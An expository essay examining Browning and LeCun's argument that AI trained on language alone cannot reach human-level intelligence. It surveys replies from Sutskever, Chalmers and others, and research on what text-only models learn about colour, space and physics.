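# Browning and LeCun's "AI and the Limits of Language" and the case against human-level AI from language models

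## The essay and its argument

*AI and the Limits of Language* is an essay by the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which Noema magazine published on August 23, 2022. It responded to a public dispute over LaMDA, a Google chatbot that Blake Lemoine, an engineer at the company, had declared a person. Some people scoffed, while others thought the next such program might be one. Browning and LeCun saw a wider confusion behind the dispute. Programs like LaMDA had passed one test of common sense after another, yet they still produced nonsense and dangerous advice. Browning and LeCun asked how these programs could be "so smart, yet also seem so limited." They blamed language itself, which they think can convey only part of what people know.

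Browning was then a postdoctoral researcher in New York University's computer science department, working on the philosophy of AI. LeCun was a professor at the same university and chief AI scientist at Meta. He had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on deep learning, the technique behind LaMDA and nearly all other recent AI. He has since left Meta and is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, according to the biographical note to LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*.

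LaMDA is a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a large collection of simple equations with adjustable numbers called parameters. In the usual procedure, described by Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, training software takes a passage, mostly from the web, and hides the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The network predicts the token from those before it. The software then compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to make a better prediction more likely. GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI released in 2020, learned this way from billions of words. Developers usually add a second stage, called fine-tuning. In the version that *Communications of the ACM* describes, people score sample answers,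 a second network learns to predict their scores, and developers use the predicted scores to adjust the first network. Neither stage requires pictures, sounds or contact with objects. The essay is about text-only models, which are trained without any of these.

### The argument in five steps

Browning and LeCun wrote for a general magazine and did not number their premises. In its strongest form the argument goes like this.

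1. Not all knowledge is linguistic. The authors oppose a view that they trace through much of 19th- and 20th-century philosophy, on which knowing something means thinking the right sentence and grasping its links to other true sentences. Early AI researchers worked from the same idea when they typed in databases of logically connected statements by hand. But people also know things through maps, mental images and practised skill. IKEA prints its assembly instructions as drawings, and apprentices learn precise movements by copying someone who has mastered them. Crows, octopuses and primates manage a good deal of intelligent behavior with no language at all.

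2. Every way of representing things keeps some information and loses some, and language loses the concrete. Sentences are good at picking out separate objects, their properties and the relations between them. They do badly with irregular shapes, with motion, or with the small adjustments a surfer makes on a wave. Reading a musical score is very different from hearing a recording of the piece, and different again from being able to play it. Pictures have their own gaps: nobody can draw "Either Picasso or Twombly". Besides language the authors recognize iconic representation (images, recordings, graphs, maps) and the distributed kind found in trained neural networks, which they compare to muscle memory. The scheme owes something to the late philosopher John Haugeland, whose paper on kinds of representation Browning, in *Making Common Sense*, had discussed a year earlier.

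3. People understand sentences because they already share a nonlinguistic understanding of the world. The essay's example is "the box was in the pen", where "pen" could mean a writing tool or a playpen. It is an old example. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a pioneer of machine translation, used it to argue that a computer would be powerless to find the right meaning even with a whole paragraph to work from, while, as Asia Times (2020) paraphrases the point, an intelligent reader sees it naturally. The reader knows roughly how big boxes and pens are. Browning and LeCun add that children's understanding of a text depends more on what they already know about its topic than on general reading strategies.

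4. A system trained on text receives only what passes through this narrow channel. It can recover a good deal of background from the surrounding words, since a term like "carburetor" brings its context along with it. It has no other source, whereas a human reader comes to the page with years of looking at things and handling them.

5. So its understanding is shallow and will never approximate a human's. The authors compare an LLM to a student who has picked up a professor's jargon, and to a mirror that seems deep and is a centimeter thick. More training would not help: "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence."

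The difficult step in the argument is from the claim that language is a narrow channel to the claim that a system trained on language alone will never reach human-level intelligence. If the trouble were only that words carry little information at a time, more words should help, and LLMs train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Browning and LeCun therefore need a difference in kind, and they assert that language is "just the wrong kind of thing" for deep understanding. Their examples mostly establish the weaker point that concrete matters are hard to put into sentences. A thousand surfers' clumsy descriptions of a wave might together convey a lot that no single description does. The essay has no separate argument that a very large body of text, taken as a whole, leaves out the necessary information.

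### What the authors concede

Browning and LeCun call language models' understanding shallow, but they grant the models quite a lot of it. They write that prediction brings "some genuine understanding". A puzzle has few right answers and endless wrong ones, so a network that must regularly predict the right answer has to learn real skills, such as explaining a joke or working through a logic problem. They see no point in refusing to call such systems intelligent. They also accept that shallow understanding is often enough, because most talk is small talk.

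What they deny is that being able to explain a thing amounts to being able to do it. A model could list the words that people find offensive and then go on to use them. (They also mention some failings specific to the models of 2022, such as short memory and poor long division.)

Browning and LeCun do not argue against neural networks in general. They say that an LLM's grasp of language is already a form of know-how, and that neural networks "excel at picking up and perfecting" patterns that are hard to put into words. By this reasoning, a similar network that learned from video or movement could acquire what an LLM misses.

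Two months earlier, on June 16, 2022, Browning and LeCun had published a much more hopeful essay, *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*. It reviewed the times critics had announced that neural networks had hit a wall, and Browning and LeCun wrote that it was wise "not to mistake hurdles for walls". In the 1960s the networks could not compute non-linear functions, and a training method called backpropagation fixed that in the 1980s. Later they lacked data and computing power, and after that they needed too many hand-labeled examples, until systems such as GPT-3 learned from unlabeled text. The supposed wall of 2022 was symbolic reasoning, the step-by-step manipulation of symbols, as in algebra. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (who replied in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*) wanted to combine neural networks with symbol-handling machinery. Browning and LeCun thought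 that networks could well learn the skill, and they cited GPT-3 and LaMDA as signs of promise.

The June essay also includes the remark that "you can't build human-like intelligence just by scaling up". The authors placed their hopes in training on more than text, larger working memory, and better world models, meaning internal representations of how things behave that let a system predict what will happen. The two essays are therefore consistent, since the authors were optimistic about the method but pessimistic about training it on text alone. Still, their warning about walls can be applied to their own argument. The limit they describe in August is a wall only if text lacks the needed information. If the information is there but hard to extract, the limit looks much like the hurdles on their own list.

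### The two premises needed to reach AGI

The August essay does not use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary. Readers still soon concluded from it that LLMs would not lead to human-level AI. The Decoder, a technology news site, said the essay explained why LLMs "cannot lead the way to human-like AI", and The Hedgehog Review cited it in a 2023 article on why AGI remains elusive.

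The conclusion that LLM-driven AI will not reach AGI follows from the essay only with two added premises. The first is that AGI requires humanlike understanding. Browning and LeCun judge machines against people throughout, and at one point against what it takes to be aware or to be a person. Someone who defines AGI by the work a system can do may not care whether it meets those standards. If a surface understanding is enough for most conversation, it could also be enough for a good deal of work, and the essay does not settle how much.

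The other added premise is that the systems learn from language alone. Whether this is true depends on the system, and it is true of GPT-3. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) describes a commercial bet that matches the premise, that superhuman AI could emerge from learning patterns in language at sufficient scale. If the essay is right, that bet fails, at least where "superhuman" includes humanlike understanding. But the premise is false of multimodal models, which are trained on images, sound or video as well as text, even those built around an LLM. Such models existed in 2022, and the June essay discusses one, the image generator DALL-E.

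LeCun does hold a wider view than the 2022 essay argues for. In a lecture on April 1, 2026, he said that LLMs are not the future of AI and that humanlike intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). That forecast needs separate support because it covers many systems that the essay's argument does not.

### Passing a common-sense test without common sense

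In *Language, Common Sense, and the Winograd Schema Challenge*, Browning and LeCun (2023) explain why high scores on tests of common sense, which look like evidence against the essay, do not persuade them. The Winograd Schema Challenge consists of paired sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In the standard example, a trophy won't go into a suitcase "because it's too big", and the machine has to work out that "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase.

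Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, the computer scientists who developed the test, wanted questions that nobody could answer from word statistics (*The Winograd Schema Challenge*, 2012). The two versions are almost identical but have different answers, so a machine would apparently have to know something about objects and containers. Their strongest claim was that a machine that got a series of these right would very probably be "thinking in the full-bodied sense we usually reserve for people", a line the August essay quotes. The designers preferred the more cautious claim that the machine would be showing behavior we would call thinking in a person.

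Machines later passed the test. No system did much better than chance at a contest in 2016, but by November 2019 one had reached 90.1% on a standard set of 273 questions, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). Two of the test's designers co-wrote that paper, and they accept that solving the schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. Word associations gave away the answers to some questions. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a sports car that passed a mail truck "because it was going faster", which a model can answer just because "sports car" and "fast" tend to occur together. The designers had warned against this kind of question, using the example of a racecar and a school bus.

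Browning and LeCun's objection would hold even if the test's questions were flawless. They argue that working out what a pronoun refers to seemed to require common sense only under an old view, associated with early symbolic AI, of how understanding a sentence relates to knowledge of the world. Without that view, the test measures competence with language. They conclude that any linguistic test is unlikely to reveal much about common sense or genuine intelligence.

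This protects the August essay but weakens its argument in two ways. People may well use their knowledge of playpens to understand "the box was in the pen", but if a model can settle such sentences from patterns in text, then settling them does not require nonlinguistic understanding. The essay also offers the nonsense that LLMs produce in conversation as a sign of their shallowness, but someone who sets aside every success on a verbal test cannot put much weight on verbal failures. On Browning and LeCun's own view, better evidence would come from what a system can predict or do in the world.

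### Language and thought in the brain

The first premise, that not all knowledge is linguistic, has good support from neuroscience. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) review two decades of evidence in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke, can still solve mathematical problems, reason about cause and effect, work out what another person believes and find their way around. Deaf children who grow up for years with little or no access to language can still learn mathematics and build chains of causal reasoning, although some of their reasoning develops late. Conversely, people with some genetic disorders have an intellectual disability but nearly typical language. In brain scans of healthy people, a network of regions, usually in the left hemisphere, responds to language whether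 people hear it, read it or see it signed, but is largely inactive while they do mathematics or logic or read computer code.

Not everyone fully accepts that language and thought are separate. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, report that patients with more severe language impairments did worse on complex reasoning tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues would expect some of this, because the brain regions for language lie close to those for reasoning and one stroke can damage both. Ivanova and colleagues (2021), in *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, found that the language network responds when people interpret pictures of events, though people with severe aphasia could do the task without it. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language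 and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately in children. Watumull, in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, rejects the separation and argues that language creates thoughts. But Browning and LeCun's argument requires only that a good deal of knowledge can exist without language, and it is hard to explain otherwise how patients who lost nearly all their language could still do arithmetic.

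The brain evidence does not support the view that an LLM is like a language network cut off from the rest of the brain, fluent but unable to think. That evidence concerns which brain tissue people use for which task, not what an artificial network can learn to compute from text, and an artificial network need not divide its work as the brain does. For example, the brain's language network does not do arithmetic, but text is full of sums, and a model that has to predict the number after an equals sign will predict better if it can add. Fedorenko and colleagues themselves call language a critical source of information for learning about the world.

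Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle's *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) gives some direct evidence on how LLMs are organized inside. The researchers looked in five LLMs for the circuits behind ten tasks. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to perform a task. Half the tasks concerned the form of language, such as grammar, and half concerned its use, such as reasoning and recalling facts. The circuits for form shared little with the circuits for use, which resembles the separation in the brain. But the circuits for form also shared little with one another, so the researchers found no single language network. They did find a partial division when they tried circuits on tasks other than their own, because the circuits for form did better on other tasks of form than on tasks of use.

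Mahowald and colleagues, including Fedorenko, draw a more careful conclusion than the picture of a severed language network suggests. In the LLMs they examined, grammar was close to human level but reasoning was patchy, and they doubt that predicting words is necessarily enough to master reasoning. They also observe that people put so much of their reasoning and everyday knowledge into words that LLMs acquire "a variety of non-linguistic capacities" from text. They write that how far this can go depends on open questions about how much information language contains and how a model uses it.

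## The replies from defenders of language models

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that a network could learn a great deal about the world from text alone. The journalist Craig Smith interviewed him for the March 15, 2023, episode of the podcast Eye on A.I. Smith asked him about the Noema essay's main claim, that most human knowledge is nonlinguistic, and about LeCun's complaint that LLMs have no world model, but not about the essay itself.

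### Predicting text and modeling the world

Critics often say that LLMs learn only the statistics of language. Sutskever accepted the description but considered this a substantial achievement. He argued that a system has to model the process that produced the data in order to predict the data well. He gave an example the same week in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). If a network can predict the name of the culprit just before the detective reveals it on the last page of a novel, it has presumably understood something of the clues.

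Sutskever also called text a projection of the world, because what people write depends on what happens in it. He told Huang that a network that learns to predict enough text is "learning a world model".

Sutskever thought it was desirable, but not necessary, to train on images as well as text, because a network learns some things faster that way. He claimed that a model given enough text would gain the same knowledge more slowly, even about color.

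Sutskever gave the shortest version of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)* (2026), a critical commentary, quotes this line and objects that it presents data compression as conscious comprehension. But the argument doesn't require consciousness, because Sutskever's claim still contradicts the essay if "understand" just means "have an accurate internal model of".

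The more serious difficulty is the word "well". A network's average error is lowest when its predicted probabilities match the real ones, so if a fact about the world affects which words come next, a network that uses the fact will do better than one that ignores it. Training therefore pushes the network toward building a world model, but we can't infer from this how good the model will be. The network may find a shortcut, as with the sports car and the mail truck. And if a fact matters to only one sentence in a billion, ignoring it barely raises the average error.

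LeCun (2023) was not persuaded. A day after the podcast came out, he recommended an article by Smith about the dispute. He summed it up as the question of whether AI systems must ultimately have some grounding in reality, and answered, "I say yes."

### What can be inferred from text

Browning and LeCun base their argument on what sentences fail to show. Sutskever's reply depends on the fact that text can contain enough information to work something out without displaying it. For example, a table of the straight-line distances between a country's cities does not show the country's shape, but anyone with a compass can draw the map from it, because only one arrangement of the cities fits all the distances. So even if language does not display this knowledge, it does not follow that a system cannot infer it from language.

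The same table also illustrates a real limit. It fits the map and its mirror image equally well, and a learner can't work out from it which way is north. Adding more cities would not resolve either ambiguity. In general, if people in two possible worlds would write the same things equally often, a learner can't determine from any amount of their writing which world it comes from. Even a slight difference in what they would write can be found, though that may take an enormous amount of text.

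The essay's best answer to Sutskever is therefore that some information never enters text. A surfer who shifts weight on a wave does not write down the pressure on each foot, and could not do so if asked. LeCun made this argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). When Fridman asked whether language might already hold enough to build an understanding of the physical world, LeCun replied that the environment is "just much richer than what you can express in language". He added that the grounding could come from a simulated environment instead of physical reality.

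Bodily skill is the obvious example of what text leaves out, but there may be others. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a philosophy blog post, wrote that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. The commenter explained this by saying that the models learn from written opinions, while the real grounds of a decision are often unwritten, especially in appeals courts. Another commenter extended the point to all the thoughts people have that never reach a dataset, which a system would need in order to predict how people behave.

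The example of the judges is good but not conclusive. Judges' unwritten motives affect their votes, which are on the record, and decades of journalism and scholarship describe what moves judges. A model might infer the motives from this material, and might still follow the written law when deciding a case because its developers trained it to give principled answers. The pressure on the surfer's feet supports the essay better, since hardly anything people write depends on its exact value. It is harder to say how much this matters for intelligence in general, because a system could lack those numbers and still be excellent at engineering or at judging surfing.

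### Chalmers on thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers replies to the essay by name in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in January 2023. He quotes Browning and LeCun's remark that LLMs' "knowledge begins and ends with more words", and groups them with other critics who think that words need sensory grounding, a connection through perception or action to the things they stand for. As Chalmers summarizes the critics' case, language models have no senses and genuine thought requires senses, so language models do not genuinely think.

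Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise. To refute it, he needs only one possible being that thinks and has never been able to sense anything. This being, which he calls a pure thinker, has no sight, hearing, touch or bodily feeling, and no mental images. The 11th-century philosopher Avicenna described a forerunner, the "floating man", who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they do not touch. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

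Chalmers's example of a pure thinker is an imaginary AI system that starts with arithmetic, judges that one plus one is two, and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Nothing in this description seems incoherent, and Chalmers holds that we should accept that something is possible if we can coherently conceive of it, unless we find a reason not to. He does not claim that a human could be a pure thinker. A baby born with no working senses would very likely never learn to think.

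Chalmers looks for such a reason in several theories that tie thought to the senses, the body or the environment. Each theory has a weak version, in which some thought depends on these things, and a strong version, in which all thought does. Only the strong versions would rule out a pure thinker, and he finds them much less plausible. For instance, the concept of red probably has a sensory component, but the concept of two probably does not. He admits that his quick arguments are "far from conclusive".

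A pure thinker would lack a full grasp of many things. In a well-known thought experiment, a scientist named Mary has learned every physical fact about color inside a black-and-white room, and a pure thinker would know about red only as she does. It would not fully understand walking or dancing, or know how to ride a bicycle. It could have a mathematical idea of space, but arguably not the one people get from looking around them. It also could not think about Barack Obama or water in the ordinary way, because it would have had no contact with either.

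An LLM is in a better position because it receives text, so Chalmers also imagines a pure thinker that can understand and produce language. It could think about Obama much as people think about someone they have only read about, because the name reaches it through a chain of speakers going back to Obama himself. Its grasp of colors, bodily actions and perhaps space would be incomplete. Chalmers concludes that a lack of senses does not by itself prevent an LLM from thinking or understanding, but he leaves open whether LLMs do think.

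Chalmers's argument mostly does not address the position of Browning and LeCun, who grant LLMs some real understanding. He says his opponents commonly hold that LLMs' capacity for thought is "deeply limited if not absent altogether", but his formal argument deals only with the claim that it is absent. He concedes much of the claim that it is limited. His list of what a being without senses could not fully grasp is close to the essay's list of what language handles badly.

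The last part of the paper gets closer to the real disagreement, over how much these limits matter. Chalmers asks whether senses would improve a system's thinking on tasks that don't involve sensing. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 with and without image processing on exams for human students, and the scores were usually equal or nearly so. Chalmers also proposes a thought experiment in which someone spells out all of a multimodal model's image data as text and trains a text-only model on it. If the two models were powerful enough and otherwise similar, he would expect them to do equally well, because they would have the same information.

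Browning and LeCun could answer both points. The exams test people mostly through words, so they are a poor way to detect what words leave out. An image written out as millions of numbers is text only in a technical sense, and the essay is about the sentences people actually write, which do not contain the image. If the information matters and not its format, as Chalmers says, then a model trained on ordinary writing lacks whatever that writing omits.

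Chalmers makes a stronger point about know-how, the ability to do something rather than describe it. He agrees that a text-only model has no bodily know-how. But he reports that researchers have adapted what such models learn from text to control a body, with only brief further training. If verbal knowledge were as far from skill as the essay suggests, training on text should have given the researchers little they could use.

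### The New York University debate

The two sides met on March 24, 2023, at a public debate held by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*. LeCun, Browning and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake were billed as answering yes, and Chalmers, the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and the psychologist Gary Lupyan as answering no.

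LeCun and Browning argued the position of their essay. Lake and Gregory Murphy had recently argued that word meanings must be grounded in perception and action, in both people and machines. This claim is stronger than the essay's because it makes grounding necessary for words to mean anything at all.

Pavlick based her case on experiments in which she and her colleagues had found that models trained on text about colors or directions arrange them internally in nearly the same pattern as multimodal models do. Lupyan has argued in his published work that people, too, learn much of what they know about the perceptible world from language. If he is right, the essay overstates the contrast between a reader with years of direct experience and a model with only words, because a good part of the reader's knowledge also came through words.

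Chalmers's slides, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), give a more qualified answer than the "no" on the program. He says that LLMs need sensory grounding for some kinds of thinking and understanding, but not for thinking and understanding in general, or to perform well enough on cognitive tasks. On whether current LLMs understand, he answers "mu", a Zen term for rejecting a question. A system can behave as if it understands, or have the experience of understanding, and Chalmers thought that the LLMs of the time might do the first but not the second. At some point, whether that counts as "really" understanding becomes a question about words.

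With these qualifications, the two sides held similar views on meaning. They still disagreed on whether a system without senses could perform well enough on cognitive tasks. This disagreement matters most for human-level AI, because people usually care about what such a system can do.

### LeCun and Brown

In the second half of 2025, LeCun defended a broader position than the essay's in a debate with Adam Brown, a physicist who works on AI at Google DeepMind. Janna Levin moderated the debate, which appears in Pioneer Works' *Deep Thoughts of Artificial Minds*. Brown was replying to LeCun, not to the essay. He holds the scaling view, that larger models trained with more data and computing power will keep gaining general ability without a fundamentally new design.

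According to The Decoder, Brown compared next-token prediction to evolution, in which a rule as simple as "leave more offspring" has produced complicated creatures. He pointed out that models had solved Math Olympiad problems that were not in their training data, and that researchers had found circuits for mathematics inside them that nobody had programmed. He saw no sign that progress was leveling off.

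LeCun's reply focused on how much data the systems need. An LLM may train on about 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. He estimated this at about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, roughly as much data as a four-year-old has taken in through the eyes. The child has learned how objects move and fall, while LLMs struggle with basic physical tasks and no robot can clear a dinner table. LeCun also argued that predicting one token after another works for language, which has a finite vocabulary, but not for the continuous physical world.

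The comparison with the child is weaker than it looks because one second of vision is much like the next, so a byte of video usually carries less new information than a byte of text. Children also learn physics from less experience than machines need, but this difference in efficiency does not show that machines cannot learn it. According to *Do LLMs Understand?*, Thoughtful Technologist's summary of the event, Brown made a similar point about chess programs, which play far more games than any human and end up far better.

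According to the same summary, when asked whether LLMs understand meaning, Brown said "Yes" and LeCun said "Sort of". LeCun's answer was close to what the essay had said in 2022, but the essay's thesis was no longer the main subject. He was now objecting to a method of prediction, including its use on video, and whether that objection is right does not depend on whether text contains everything a system needs to know. LeCun had not softened his position by April 2026, when he told the audience at Brown University that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart".

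### The claim that LLMs are already there

Some defenders think the argument is over because current LLMs already have general intelligence. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the machine learning researcher Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen reach this conclusion in the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). As Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego explains, they take general intelligence to mean competence in many areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, with real depth in each. They do not require perfection or mastery of everything, which no person has, or a humanlike way of working, since the human brain is only one way to build a mind.

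They then judge LLMs by three levels of increasingly demanding evidence, much as we judge people. The first is adequate conversation. The second is gold-medal performance in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which very few humans make. They judge that the best LLMs have reached the first two levels.

Some defenders of language models answer the general objection that intelligence requires a body, rather than Browning and LeCun's version of it. Their counterexample is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech and was no less intelligent for it. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence requires the ability to move. It does not answer the essay's argument, because Hawking could see and hear, and had walked and handled things for years before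 he became ill. Chalmers avoided this problem by asking whether a thinker must ever have had the capacity to sense.

The article is more relevant to the added premise that AGI requires humanlike understanding, which Chen and colleagues reject. If they are right, LLMs could have every gap that Browning and LeCun describe and still be generally intelligent. But their verdict does not refute the essay's literal thesis about models trained only on text, because the leading models of 2026 also learn from images.

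Several commenters on Leiter Reports thought the standard was too easy. One argued that a large enough lookup table, with a stored answer for every possible input, could pass any test taken at a keyboard and still have no intelligence. This is a fair objection to defining intelligence by behavior, but it applies less well to LLMs. A table that covered even short conversations would have to be impossibly large, so a network that handles new problems with far less storage must be doing something other than looking up answers. Another commenter complained that machines with vast memory and energy supplies should be held to a higher standard than people, and compared the article's reasoning to firing a projectile from a huge cannon and claiming to have achieved flight.

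### Sutskever's doubts about scaling

Sutskever himself had become less confident about scaling by November 2025. He had left OpenAI and was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, when he returned to Patel's podcast. He said the field was moving from an age of scaling back to an age of research, and he doubted that making the same systems a hundred times larger would transform everything. He was puzzled that models did so well on difficult tests while "the economic impact seems to be dramatically behind" (quoted in Wegner, 2026, *Ilya Sutskever Spills the Beans on AGI*). He suspected that the models generalize much worse than people do, so that what they learn in training carries over poorly to new situations.

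*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes these remarks to undermine the case that LLMs will scale to AGI. They count against the simplest form of the scaling view, although they were one researcher's judgment at one moment, and he was leading a company built on finding new methods. They give less support to Browning and LeCun's essay. Sutskever's complaint that current models are not good enough learners is consistent with his 2023 claim that text contains enough information about the world for a good enough learner to recover it. A model that generalizes poorly from text could also generalize just as poorly from video.

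## How much text can teach about the physical world

LeCun had made a much more lopsided comparison between what an LLM reads and what a child sees on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024, more than a year before his debate with Brown. He said that a typical LLM trains on about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, roughly all the public text on the internet. At two bytes per token, that is 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second. At that rate, the child has taken in about 1.15 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes through the eyes, more than 50 times what the LLM got from text. LeCun concluded that people get most of their knowledge from observing the world and acting in it.

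The multiplication is correct, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. Two bytes are enough to store a token's number in a vocabulary list, but an English token averages about four characters, so counting characters would halve the gap. The figure for the optic nerve matters much more. In a later version of the sum, reported in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, LeCun used about one megabyte a second and put the LLM's training data at 10<sup>14</sup> bytes. At that rate one optic nerve delivers about 6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes in 16,000 hours, and two deliver a little over 10<sup>14</sup>. The child and the LLM then receive about the same amount of data, as they did in the debate with Brown. LeCun still concludes, in IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, that training on text alone will never lead to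 human-level intelligence, but if he is right, the reason can't be that there is too little text.

Fridman objected that a byte of text carries more information than a byte of video. LeCun agreed but thought this was a disadvantage. Learning by prediction works by finding redundancy, which means that one part of the data can be predicted from another. Video is highly redundant because solid objects keep their shape from one frame to the next, and a network can discover this by having to predict the frames. LeCun is certainly right about the extreme case, since perfectly compressed text would look random and a network could learn nothing by trying to predict it.

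Ordinary writing is nowhere near that extreme, or LLMs could not predict it as well as they do. People also describe the same things repeatedly in different words. In the same interview, LeCun described a decade of attempts to learn from images and video by filling in missing parts as "a complete failure", although the same method works very well on text. He blamed unpredictable details, such as the texture of a carpet the camera has not reached yet, and he wants networks to predict an abstract summary of the scene instead. His diagnosis is sensible, but it means that a good part of the child's 10<sup>15</sup> bytes is detail a learner has to throw away.

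Children born blind are a problem for any calculation based on the optic nerve, because they receive none of that data and still grow up with human intelligence. According to IBM, LeCun answered that blind children get their data through touch. This is a reasonable defense of the view that children need some contact with the world, since blind children also hear, move around and handle things. But it suggests that the amount of visual data is unimportant, since a child can learn how the world works without any of it.

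### The object on the table

LeCun had given a more concrete argument on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. Everyone knows that if he pushes a table with an object on it, the object will move too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said, and so even a "GPT 5000" trained on text would never learn it. He compared the hope of getting common sense from text to Cyc, a project that had spent decades writing down everyday facts by hand.

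Later models gave the right answer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a year after LeCun's prediction, GPT-4 handled such questions easily. But LeCun's claim was about text alone, and GPT-4 is a poor counterexample because OpenAI trained it on images as well.

A bigger problem is that transcripts of the interview are now on the web, with the question and its answer a few lines apart, and people have repeated both many times since. Any model trained on web pages from after January 2022 may have LeCun's own explanation in its training data. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he gave a general response to successes of this kind, saying that LLMs do well on situations like those in their training data and otherwise "regurgitate the template". He was talking about planning, but the same reply would apply to the table example.

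A better test would change the situation so that the remembered answer is wrong. If someone jerks a slippery table hard enough, a glass on it stays almost where it was while the table slides out from under it. A marble rolls, and a tall vase may tip over. A model that gets many such variations right, including unpublished ones, has probably learned something more general than a memorized sentence.

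LeCun's claim about what text contains was also too strong, because text can reflect the fact that moving a table moves the things on it without stating it. Novelists write about people who bump into tables and spill the coffee, and moving companies tell customers to clear their desks first. Cyc is a misleading comparison because people had to write down each fact for it.

### What models recover from text

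Researchers can learn more by comparing how a model organizes a whole subject with how people perceive it. Abdou and colleagues did this for color in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They took the embeddings of color words, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent them, from text-only models such as BERT. They compared these with the positions of color samples in a standard color space, where the distance between two colors roughly matches how different they look. The arrangements corresponded significantly, and the match was better for warm colors than for cool ones. This gives some support to Sutskever's claim that text can teach a network about color.

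A model's representations can match the relations between colors, such as orange falling between red and yellow, without containing anything that resembles the look of orange. Similarly, a table of distances gives the layout of a country's cities without showing which way is north.

Marjieh and colleagues extended the approach to six kinds of perception in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. They asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colors, pitches, loudness levels, consonants, tastes and instrument sounds, all described in words or symbols. In every domain, the models' ratings correlated with those of people who had seen, heard or tasted the real things. The researchers could use the models' ratings to reconstruct the color wheel and the pitch spiral, on which notes an octave apart lie close together. Training on images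 did not reliably make GPT-4 better at judging color.

These results are impressive, but the models had an advantage because scientists and musicians have written about the color wheel and the octave for centuries. The researchers also identified colors by their web codes, which are numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model could estimate some similarities between colors from the digits.

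In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether text-only models represent where places are. They fed the names of tens of thousands of places to Meta's Llama 2 models and recorded the numbers computed inside the network. They then fitted a probe, a simple weighted sum of those numbers, to predict each place's latitude and longitude, and tested it on places they had held back. With the largest model, the probe accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in the locations of places worldwide, but probing worked much less well for locations within New York City. A similar probe recovered dates, such as when historical figures died.

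A successful probe shows that the network contains the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it to answer questions. The researchers also supplied true coordinates to fit the probe, so the probe, not the model, determined which way was north, but the relative positions had to come from the text. The poor result for New York City makes sense because writers often mention that Lyon is in France but seldom say how far one corner shop is from another.

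*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on text helps a model process images later. In more than 100 controlled experiments, the researchers trained LLMs of five sizes on different mixtures of text, then connected them to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into numbers the LLM can use. LLMs trained on more code, mathematics and academic writing became better at reasoning about pictures. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but the benefit soon leveled off. The ability to perceive what is in a picture depended more on the encoder and the later training with images.

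That last finding partly supports both sides. Much of what people call visual intelligence turns out to be general reasoning, which a network can learn from text before training on any images. But the researchers still needed images to teach the models to see.

### Where text-trained models do worse

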